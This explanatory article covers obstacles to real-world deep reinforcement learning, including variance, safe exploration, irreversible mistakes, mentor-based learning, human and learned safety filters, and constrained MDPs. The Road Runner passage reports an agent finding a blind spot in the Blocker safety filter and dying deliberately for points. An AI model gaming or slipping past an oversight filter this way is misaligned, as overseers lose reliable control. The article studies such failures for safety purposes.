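# Safety constraints and high variance as obstacles to deep reinforcement learning in the real world

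## What is deep reinforcement learning, and what changes when it leaves the simulator?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, a large adjustable function that can take in raw inputs such as camera images or sensor readings. It has produced programs that beat top professionals at Go and programs that learned video games from the pixels on the screen. Developers now use it to train language models too.

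Most of the early successes of deep reinforcement learning came in games and simulated worlds. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) observed that use on real systems came much more slowly. Two obstacles account for a good part of the delay. First, the trials can do harm, and limits on behaviour are hard to enforce while the network is still learning. Second, the outcome of training is hard to predict, because two runs that differ only in their random numbers can end in very different behaviour. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) describes this variance as an obstacle wherever safety and predictability matter, and its examples include medical testing and self-driving cars.

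### A cooling plant as a learning problem

A chiller plant makes the cold water used to air-condition a large building. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues put a learning program in control of two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The program cut energy use by about 9% on the campus and 13% in the complex, compared with the existing rule-based controllers.

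The program is called the *agent*, and the plant, the building and the weather together form its *environment*. Every five minutes the agent received the *state*, a set of 50 numbers such as temperatures, water flow and which machines were running. It then output an *action* with 12 components, made up of on/off commands and setpoints, which are target values for ordinary controllers to hold. The *reward* was the negative of the energy used over the next five minutes, so using less energy gave a higher reward. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions.

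An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end. When a robot arm sorts parts, each episode ends with the part in the bin or on the floor. A chiller plant runs continuously, so Luo and colleagues judged each action over a fixed period ahead. The *return* is the total reward over an episode or fixed period. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. With the plant's five-minute steps, the same γ would correspond to about an hour and forty minutes.

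The formal version is a *Markov decision process*, a tuple ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, r is the reward and γ the discount factor. The word "Markov" carries an assumption: the present state contains everything that past states could reveal about the future. The plant's 50 readings fall short of that, because they omit, for instance, the mineral scale building up inside the heat exchangers. The agent's objective is to find the policy with the largest expected return:

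J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The E stands for an average over everything random, including the weather, the starting state and any random choices in the policy. This average can be high even when a small share of episodes goes badly wrong. The formula also ignores anything the reward leaves out. If the reward measures only energy use, the best policy for a chiller plant is to switch it off. Luo and colleagues therefore worked with the building managers to specify 59 limits on the actions and 24 on the sensor readings that might follow.

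### Learning values, or adjusting the policy directly

*Value-based* methods learn to predict returns and then choose the action with the best prediction. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Both obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation: the value now equals the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the system lands. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, turns the rule into a correction after every step:

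Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is a small step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose the estimate for "run two chillers" is −900 kilowatt-hours, the plant then uses 50, and the best estimate from the new state is −830. Ignoring discounting, the updated figure is −50 − 830 = −880, so the estimate moves slightly up from −900. Updating one estimate partly from another is called bootstrapping, and it can spread an error in one value to others. Luo and colleagues avoided this by training their network to predict the power the plant actually drew over the period ahead. To choose an action, their program scored about 100,000 candidates, discarded those predicted to break a limit, and normally took the one with the best energy score among the rest.

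*Policy-gradient* methods skip the detour through values. The policy is a network with adjustable parameters θ that outputs a probability for each action, and training changes θ in the direction that raises J. The following identity gives that direction, with G standing for the return of a whole episode:

∇J(θ) = E[ G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

For each action taken, the gradient of the logarithm is the change in θ that would make that action more likely. Multiplying by G means that actions from good episodes gain more probability than actions from bad ones. The formula does not require p, so nobody has to model the plant. However, every action in an episode is weighted by the same number, whether or not it helped, and an estimate from a few episodes can point far from the true direction. Many algorithms, called *actor-critic* methods, therefore train a value function alongside the policy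 and use it as a baseline, so that an action is reinforced only when the result is better than expected.

Neither family is better in every way. As Murphy notes, policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, while Q-learning can diverge when a network replaces the table of values. But noisy gradients can make policy-gradient methods slow to learn.

Both kinds of method need *exploration*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best to learn what they lead to. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. In the cooling project, the old controller did not explore. It followed fixed rules, so its logs contained the same settings over and over. A network trained on those logs often predicted energy use from the state alone, so it scored well on the logs but was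 useless for choosing between actions. Luo and colleagues got better data by exploring selectively. They trained several networks on the same records, each with different random starting weights and a different data order, and used the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. Uncertainty counted against an action in normal operation and in its favour on exploratory steps.

The neural network lets the agent generalise. A table with ten levels for each of 50 sensors would need 10⁵⁰ rows, and the plant would only ever visit a tiny fraction of them. A network can fill in the unvisited states from similar ones, but it loses the guarantees that a table provides. With an exact table and a known p, each sweep of a classical method called value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With a network, correcting the prediction for one state also shifts the predictions for others,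 sometimes for the worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a complication peculiar to reinforcement learning, which is that the agent's own policy generates the training data. A poor policy gathers poor data, and the next policy has to learn from it.

### What the simulator gave away free

Much of this difficulty doesn't appear in a simulator, which offers unlimited attempts, instant resets, harmless failures and as many parallel copies as the computer can run.

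Deep reinforcement learning takes many attempts. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues trained two leading algorithms on simulated bodies such as a walker and a humanoid, and each run lasted 30,000 episodes, or attempts. At one minute per attempt, a real robot arm would need about three weeks of nonstop work to complete one run. The chiller plant produced about 300 samples a day, and its managers expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks.

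Resets matter for comparing policies as much as for learning them. A simulator can replay the same morning under two policies, which is impossible in a real building. Luo and colleagues therefore alternated the two controllers day by day, discarded the two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Three months of testing at each site gave them one comparison between the old controller and the new one, and left no time to find out which parts of their design had produced the savings. With a robot, a person usually has to do the reset by putting things back by hand.

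A simulated fall is harmless, but a real one can break the machine or hurt someone nearby. Agents trained in the real world therefore have to explore more cautiously. An agent that explores little collects data on only a narrow range of behaviour, and learns little about anything outside it.

Researchers routinely run hundreds or thousands of simulated environments in parallel, but there is often only one real system. A fleet of robots helps, though each robot wears differently and behaves a little differently from the others.

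Training a policy in simulation and then moving it to the real system works where a good simulator exists. Luo and colleagues had none accurate enough, and for many older buildings the effort of building a physical model is hard to justify. Even a good simulator differs from the real system, and this *sim-to-real gap* can make a policy fail on transfer. In the 2020 study, changing just one physical property, such as the length of a limb or the friction of a contact, in many cases caused complete failure in policies that had already mastered their tasks.

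### The nine challenges

The 2019 paper by Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester gives the classic list of nine challenges that separate reinforcement learning research from real-world use. The 2020 study reordered the list and added simulated tests for every challenge except explainability. Neither paper groups the challenges by whether they concern safety constraints or high variance, and several concern both.

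| Challenge (2020 order) | Mainly a matter of |
|---|---|
| 1. Learning on the live system from few samples | safety and unreliable outcomes |
| 2. Delays in sensors, actuators or rewards | neither directly |
| 3. States and actions with many dimensions | neither directly |
| 4. Limits the system must never, or only rarely, break | safety |
| 5. Conditions that are hidden, random or drifting | unreliable outcomes |
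| 6. Several goals at once, or a poorly specified reward | safety and unreliable outcomes |
| 7. Choosing actions fast enough for the system | neither directly |
| 8. Learning from fixed logs of another controller | safety and unreliable outcomes |
| 9. Policies that operators can understand | safety |

The eighth item, learning from logs, avoids dangerous trials on the machine, but someone must then judge the new policy before it has ever run. The sixth belongs partly under reliability because the 2019 paper calls for good performance on every robot in a factory, not just a good average. The fourth changed from "safety constraints" to "system constraints" between versions because operators also set limits to save money or keep equipment in service.

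Dulac-Arnold and colleagues do not list differences between training runs as a separate challenge, though they ran each experiment with five seeds and reported the spread. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices. Other researchers have addressed these differences, and they use the word "variance" for at least three different things.

### Three things called variance

*Run-to-run variation* is the difference between policies that the same algorithm produces with the same settings but different random seeds. *GzDRL* (2026) measures it in a simulated task where a drone learns to hover. Five runs with one seed produced networks with identical parameters and a final return of 18.43 each time. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7% of the mean. The study tested every policy on the same episodes, so the spread came from training.

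*Episode-to-episode variation* is the difference in a fixed policy's performance from one attempt to the next, for example because a part lies at a different angle or the afternoon is hotter. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures it separately from the spread across training runs and the swings in performance during a single run. For each, the paper reports both the width of the distribution and the average of its worst cases, because a narrow distribution can still have a disastrous tail.

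The two add up in a simple way. If G is the return of one episode, run by one freshly trained policy, then

Var(G) = Var[ J(π) ] + E[ Var(G | π) ]

where the outer variance and the outer average both run over seeds. The first term is run-to-run variation and the second is episode-to-episode variation. Testing a policy on a thousand episodes averages away almost all of the second term and leaves the first untouched. It yields a precise figure for that policy and says nothing about the next one the algorithm will produce.

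On hardware, differences between training seeds are easy to confuse with noise between repeated tests of the same policy. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested several policies on a low-cost robot arm. They had learned by imitating people, without rewards, but the statistical problem is the same. A single trained policy did not score the same twice. For one method, ACT, this noise could explain the differences between the four seeds. For another, SmolVLA, the differences between seeds were real and lay in whether the arm started moving at all. Without the repeat tests, both results would have looked like seed effects.

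*Gradient variance* is the noise in the estimated direction in which training should change the network. It is a property of individual training updates and can't be seen in the finished machine. It can contribute to run-to-run variation, since noisy updates lead different runs to learn different things, but the two are distinct. The same-seed drone runs also learned from random samples, yet they ended up identical because the seed made the randomness the same each time. Runs on a real plant can't be repeated this way, because a seed fixes the random choices in the software but not conditions such as the weather.

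People still confuse variation within a training run with variation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, warns readers against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the spread within one evaluation, to decide how many seeds a result needs. For a building owner, episode-to-episode variation describes how the installed controller's performance changes from day to day, while run-to-run variation matters each time someone retrains the controller, as Luo and colleagues did every day.

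## Why is learning by trial and error dangerous in a real environment?

An agent with no preset limits has only the reward to guide it. It learns that an action is harmful by taking it, or by taking one similar enough for its network to generalise from. On a road or in a chemical plant, the harm is done before the agent can learn from it, and some harm is permanent. Luo and colleagues gave their program 83 limits to stay within before they let it run a chiller.

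### Walking beside a cliff

Exploration can cause harm even after the agent has found the best route. Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate this in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* with a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move earns a reward of −1, except that stepping onto a cliff square earns −100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route takes 13 moves, going up one square, right along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal.

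Suppose the agent already knows this route but explores with ε = 0.1, so that one move in ten is random. A random move can go in any of four directions, which gives each direction a 2.5% chance. Eleven moves on the route begin beside the cliff: the first one, from the start square, and the ten along the edge. Ignoring the few extra steps that other random moves add, the chance of at least one fall is

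1 − 0.975¹¹ ≈ 0.24

So the agent falls in about 24% of episodes, although it has nothing left to learn about the grid.

Q-learning settles on this route and stays there. Its update rule values the next square by the best action available in it, max Q(s′, a′), even though the agent will sometimes take a different one. Squares at the edge therefore look as good as they would to an agent that never slips. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action a′ that the agent really takes next, random moves included:

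Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Over many visits, Sarsa's value estimates come to reflect the slips. An agent that falls starts again and can fall again, so the edge route averages about 0.32 falls per episode, each losing 100 points. The route along the top of the grid takes only four more moves, so Sarsa learns to take it and, after its first move, stays well clear of the cliff. In Sutton and Barto's experiment, Sarsa collected more reward during training than Q-learning did, although Q-learning had learned the values of the shorter route. Gradually reducing ε to zero would lead both methods to the shortest route, but by then the agent would have stopped exploring.

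Even a cautious agent trained with Sarsa has to fall to find out where the cliff is. It can learn from a fall only because the fall returns it to the start undamaged.

### Why a neural network repeats its disasters

Sarsa and Q-learning on this grid store their estimates in a table, where the entry for a deadly step stays low until the agent takes that step again. A neural network doesn't store its estimates separately, so later training can overwrite what it learned about that step. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that agents with neural networks kept returning to disasters they had already learned to avoid.

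Lipton and colleagues studied the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. A DQN trains on a replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experiences. Early in training the buffer contains many disasters, and the network learns to predict low returns for the actions that cause them. The agent then avoids those actions, so hardly any new disasters enter the buffer. The old ones drop out if the buffer holds only recent experience, or become a vanishing share of the data if it holds everything. Meanwhile the network keeps adjusting to ordinary states, and its predictions for dangerous ones drift with nothing to correct them. Eventually it predicts a high return for a dangerous action again. A heavier penalty does not solve this, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the disaster.

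Lipton and colleagues built a minimal game to show the effect, with a single number as its state. A player stands on a hill and can move up or down. The reward each turn equals the player's height, but going too far over the top ends the episode. Moving down above a certain height and up below it is enough to solve the game. The DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it switched to always moving up, and the player fell. On Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled at a constant rate of failures.

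*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether forgetting or random action choice caused such relapses. The researchers used the video game Pong and declared the bottom of the screen off limits. After the agent had mastered the game, an automatic overseer blocked its attempts to enter the forbidden zone, and the researchers counted them. While the network was still learning and some actions were chosen at random, the agent made 0.012 attempts per episode, or about one every 80 episodes. The rate was higher, at 0.079, when the agent always chose its top-rated action. With learning switched off, the rate fell to 0.003 with random choice and to zero without it. Forgetting was therefore the main cause. During continued training, the probability that the network gave to a forbidden action swung between one in a billion and 0.3. A deployed policy can relapse in this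 way only if it keeps learning.

As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues propose a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to disaster within a set number of steps. Half of each of its training batches comes from a store of dangerous states that is never emptied. The method subtracts λF(s′) from the agent's learning target, where F(s′) is the estimated danger of the next state and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Training an ordinary DQN more often on its stored disasters brought no improvement.

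Results elsewhere were mixed. On the Atari game Asteroids, the fear model raised the score and reduced the number of lives lost. On Seaquest, it raised the score but left the rate of deaths about the same. On Cart-Pole, with a warning distance of only a few steps, some runs survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model signaled danger five moves before the pole fell, which was too late to recover. A longer warning distance worked better. The method also needs examples of disasters to learn from and someone to label them.

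### Mistakes that cannot be undone

All these experiments allowed the agent another attempt, which may be impossible outside a simulator. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of a robot that drops a glass and has only glue to repair it with. Whether the mistake is recoverable depends on what the robot can do, as well as on physics. The paper also distinguishes recoverability, which concerns whether any course of action leads back to the state before the mistake, from robustness, which is a statistical matter.

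Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argued in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems would break long before an agent had explored them. Much of the theory of exploration assumes instead that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. The agent can then safely visit the states it has seen least, because it can recover from any mistake. A real helicopter doesn't meet this assumption, because no policy can fly it back to the launch pad after a crash.

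Their alternative requires the agent to keep a way home. Suppose someone calls off the experiment at an unpredictable time T, when the system is in state S_T. An exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy such that

Pr[ the return policy reaches the home state from S_T ] ≥ δ

The probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the environment. For a learning helicopter, δ = 0.98 means a 98% chance of landing safely whenever the operator ends the flight.

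The agent must be able to follow the return policy using only what it knows. If the way back is either up or left and the agent can't tell which, the agent is not safe, even though a way back exists. It is also not enough to find a way back in an average of the possible environments, because two possible maps may each contain a trap in a different place, and averaging them can make both traps look escapable.

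*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a related result for planners that use a learned model to predict average outcomes. The proof uses two environments with the same average predictions. In one, a short crossing always leads to the goal. In the other, the crossing sometimes leads to a state with no exit. Since the planner receives the same predictions in both, it behaves the same way in both, so it either takes a needless detour in the first or sometimes gets stuck in the second.

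Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so exact answers are impractical for large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It guarantees safety but also forbids some safe policies. They tested it on a simulated rover crossing a real stretch of Mars, two kilometres by one. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter craters it couldn't climb out of. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the height of the ground in 15,000 steps.

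| Required chance of being able to return | Uncertainty removed (entropy) |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement did worst because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover whose safety requirement was computed from the average terrain did just as badly. Among the rovers with a proper requirement, the more cautious ones learned less. On this terrain, some safety helped exploration, but beyond a certain point the designer had to trade one for the other.

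The rover stayed safe because it was given knowledge that it had not gathered itself. Moldovan and Abbeel supplied a satellite height map accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and the slopes the rover could manage. A later paper, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), offers a comparable guarantee of return with less computation, but its agent also needs prior knowledge, because it has to start from points already known to be safe. It then works outwards, taking only steps that it has good reason to think are safe.

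A softer approach is to penalize irreversible actions. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), the agent keeps an estimate Φ of how reversible each action is and subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward. This works with both Q-learning and Sarsa. But a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, and the estimate must be right before the agent first takes an irreversible action.

### What happens to an agent that tries everything

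An agent with no prior knowledge cannot always avoid a permanent mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a minimal case called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward for ever, the other leads to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good outcome here. Methods that do offer guarantees have to assume that the agent can recover from any error, starts with some knowledge of what is safe, or can get help.

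In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent that explores thoroughly enough to be *asymptotically optimal* will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. Such an agent must eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation it is in, without resets, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

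The result depends on one assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven": no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever. If one did, an agent that found it could stop exploring. They note that the asymptotically optimal agents proposed so far would meet the same fate even without this assumption.

An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment has to keep retrying every sequence of actions for as long as the opportunity arises. To prove this, suppose the agent gives up on a sequence after a hundred poor results. It could be in an environment that has behaved in exactly the same way so far but would give maximal reward forever after the hundred-and-first attempt. If one of the sequences it must retry destroys the agent with probability at least p each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero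 as n grows. With p = 0.001, fewer than one agent in a hundred survives 5,000 attempts.

The only other possibility is that the agent becomes "incapacitated", meaning that after some point nothing it does could cause its destruction. A chess program is in that position from the start and loses nothing by it. Cohen and colleagues argue that a machine acting in the physical world would have to lose most of its normal abilities to reach it.

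The destroyed agent may still meet the definition of optimality, which compares its performance with the best possible from its present position. Once the agent is in a trap, no policy would do better. This makes the result more troubling, because even such a lenient standard leads to the agent's destruction.

The theorem applies less widely in practice than the paper's title suggests. It describes what happens over unlimited time and gives no estimate of how soon. It applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment, but the algorithms engineers use don't aim to be optimal in all of them. If we know that the hundred-and-first crash will be like the first hundred, we can exclude the environment where it differs, and the proof no longer holds. But that knowledge has to come from a source other than the agent's own trials.

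An agent can also stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian agent, which weighs each possible environment by its probability, choosing between two actions. One always pays half a point. The other pays nothing until some unknown step, which may never come, and a full point from then on. At first the uncertain action is worth trying. If it still pays nothing at step 100, the agent estimates a less than 1% chance that it ever will, and never tries it again. This is sensible, but the agent may miss the larger reward if it would have begun at step 101. Cohen or one of the two coauthors recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would lead to flight, and deciding not to try it.

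### Learning from someone who already knows

A third option is to leave dangerous exploration to someone else. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor whenever it expects to learn enough from watching. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. The mentor need not be an expert, but the designer must trust the mentor not to cause a disaster. The full version of Mentee considers every computable environment, which no real computer could do, so they tested an approximation in a simple environment.

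Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, asked how much help an agent needs from a mentor. They measure *regret*, the gap between the mentor's performance and the agent's. In ordinary learning theory, an algorithm succeeds if its average regret per step goes to zero, but one fatal crash in a million steps barely changes that average. Plaut and colleagues instead require total regret to go to zero as the planned running time grows, because the chance of surviving a whole run is the product of the chances of surviving each step. An agent with a 99.99% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

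The first result is that an agent that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the agent can't use what it learns in one section to work out which action is safe in the neighbouring ones. There are more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries a small risk of catastrophe, and these risks accumulate until a catastrophe is almost certain.

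The picture improves if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and if similar situations call for similar actions. The second condition, *local generalisation*, has a precise form. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. Then for some constant L,

| μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

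Copying what the mentor did in one situation adds little risk in another if the two situations are close together. The algorithm that Plaut and colleagues propose mostly acts on its current guess at the mentor's policy. Before acting, it looks for the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and if that situation is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random moments to improve its guess. Because learning makes mistakes rare and the distance check keeps them minor, both the total regret and the rate of asking go to zero.

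In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that must earn reward in an environment with irreversible changes and no resets. They prove that such an agent can approach the mentor's performance while becoming self-sufficient, and suggest that this may be the first formal proof of its kind for an unknown, unbounded environment.

Over T steps, the guarantee allows the algorithm to ask the mentor a number of questions that grows like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would involve about 32,000 questions with one dimension. With 50 dimensions, as many as the chiller plant had readings, the figure is about 870,000, so the mentor would have to answer a question on most steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also relies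 on a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains an open problem. They expect that records gathered in advance could considerably reduce the number of questions.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) extends the idea to several mentors. The agent uses its own uncertainty to recognise when pursuing reward has become risky, then returns control to a trusted mentor. The proofs cover performance relative to the best mentor and show that the agent's own policy won't be the first to trigger any event with a simple description. A computable version is still future work.

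### A human with a hand on the controls

Saunders and colleagues tried a practical version of this idea in 2017. A person watched a deep reinforcement learning agent play and blocked each disastrous action before it reached the game. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. The person's decisions to block or allow actions were used to train a second neural network, the Blocker, to imitate them. Once the Blocker was good enough, it permanently took over the person's role. It is an early example of a safety filter, a component that replaces a policy's unsafe actions with safe ones.

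The test used three Atari games. Because nothing in Atari is a real disaster, the researchers chose events to count as one: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A different action at the last moment could usually prevent these events. Two of the researchers oversaw the agent for 4.5 hours at reduced speed, and the Blocker then supervised it for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

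The agents caused more than ten thousand disasters in each game without supervision, but under supervision they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by other agents to enter the forbidden zone, including an agent trained to seek it out. For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received large penalties for disasters but were not blocked. Those agents caused far fewer disasters than the unsupervised ones but never stopped causing them.

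Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which can earn more points than moving on to the second. An early Blocker prevented these deaths for about 16 million frames, until the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably failed to recognise this because its training data contained too few similar examples. The agent found this weakness by searching through trial and error for whatever earned points, although nobody had designed it to attack the Blocker.

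The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames and trained the Blocker again. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, fifty times lower than the 0.005 for an agent with no supervision. That is still one death every 10,000 frames, which would be far too many for a car.

The labour needed was the other difficulty. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as the time a person takes to judge one frame, multiplied by the number of frames that go by for each attempted disaster, multiplied by the number of disasters the Blocker needs to see. For Pong this gives

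0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

The middle figure was low because a beginner constantly enters the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, it tried to enter only about once every 100,000 frames. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, teaching the overseer the same lesson would have taken 110 days of watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, they estimate at least a year. An overseer therefore takes longer to train when the agent is careful, and examples are hardest to collect for rare disasters.

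They suggest several ways to reduce the labour, such as calling the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation, or using agents that look for disasters early on. The first needs a detector that never misses a new kind of danger, which is much the same requirement that limits the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues. The scheme also needs an environment slow enough for a person to react, and disasters that a person can see coming. Pong does not always meet the last condition, because by the time a player is about to lose a point, the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

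Robotics researchers have since automated more of the overseer's work. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent trains alongside a robot's policy and learns when to step in, what correction to make and when to hand control back. A person still stands by to take over if it fails.

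## How is a safety constraint written into the learning problem?

The Blocker in Saunders and colleagues' experiments stopped dangerous actions after the agent had chosen them. A designer can also write the safety constraint into the learning problem, so that the policy itself learns to satisfy it. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty for each unit of harm from the reward.

### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

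Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route has a return of 10 and an expected cost of 0.2, where *cost* is a signal, separate from reward, that counts damage. The slow route has a return of 6 and causes no damage. The robot's owner accepts an expected cost of at most 0.05 per trip.

With a penalty of w points per unit of cost, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.2w and the slow route is worth 6. If w is below 20, the robot always takes the fast route, and its expected cost is four times the limit. If w is above 20, it always takes the slow route and uses none of the allowance. A small increase in the penalty, from 19 to 21, reverses the robot's behaviour. To find the switching point in advance, the owner would have to know the return and cost of both routes, which the robot is supposed to learn.

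*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports this happening with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot received a reward for running in a wide circle and a cost for leaving a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1, it pursued the reward and incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

Tuning such weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, according to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). No simple rule connects a weight to the cost of the resulting policy, so the designer has to test each guess with another training run.

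### Stating the limit directly

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, keeps reward and cost apart. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A CMDP adds a cost function c and a limit d to the tuple ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩. The expected cost of a policy has the same form as its expected return:

J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

The task is then to

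maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A problem with several constraints has a cost function and a limit for each one. A policy that satisfies every constraint is *feasible*. Linear programming can find the best feasible policy exactly if the states and actions are few and p is known, but neither condition holds in deep reinforcement learning.

The robot's owner can now state the limit in meaningful units, such as damage per trip, without deciding how many points of reward a collision is worth. However, discounting makes the limit much less strict for late collisions than for early ones. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 adds only about 0.13 to the discounted cost. The designer can use a separate discount factor for cost or leave cost undiscounted.

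The robot's best feasible policy is a mixture of the two routes. If it takes the fast route with probability q, its expected return is 10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 4q and its expected cost is 0.2q. Since the cost limit is 0.05, q can be at most 0.25, so the robot should take the fast route on a quarter of its trips, for an expected return of 7.

A fixed penalty would not teach the agent to randomise its actions. It turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy that never randomises. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal policy for a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) often does randomise.

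### What each kind of limit permits

The fast route's expected cost of 0.2 could come about in different ways. The robot might scrape a wall on one trip in five, at a cost of 1. Or it might have a serious crash on one trip in a hundred, at a cost of 20. If the robot takes the fast route a quarter of the time, its record looks like this:

| | If the fast route causes scrapes | If it causes crashes |
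|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per trip | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Trips with any damage | 5% | 0.25% |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of trips | 1 | 5 |
| No damage at any step | not met | not met |

**Expected cost.** A standard CMDP limits expected cost, so it treats these two robots as equally safe. It permits harm of any severity if it is rare enough, and it lets careful trips make up for careless ones. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that this averages the danger of one moment over a whole trajectory. A car has to keep its distance at every time step, because a collision takes only one. The form remains popular largely because it is convenient. Expected cost has the same structure as expected return, so the same algorithms can handle both, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint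 Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

**Probability of harm.** A *chance constraint* limits how often the total cost of an episode may exceed a budget d:

P( c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ

A chance constraint does not limit how bad the damage is in the cases it permits. If the owner allows damage on at most 1% of trips, the robot that often scrapes walls fails and the one that rarely crashes passes.

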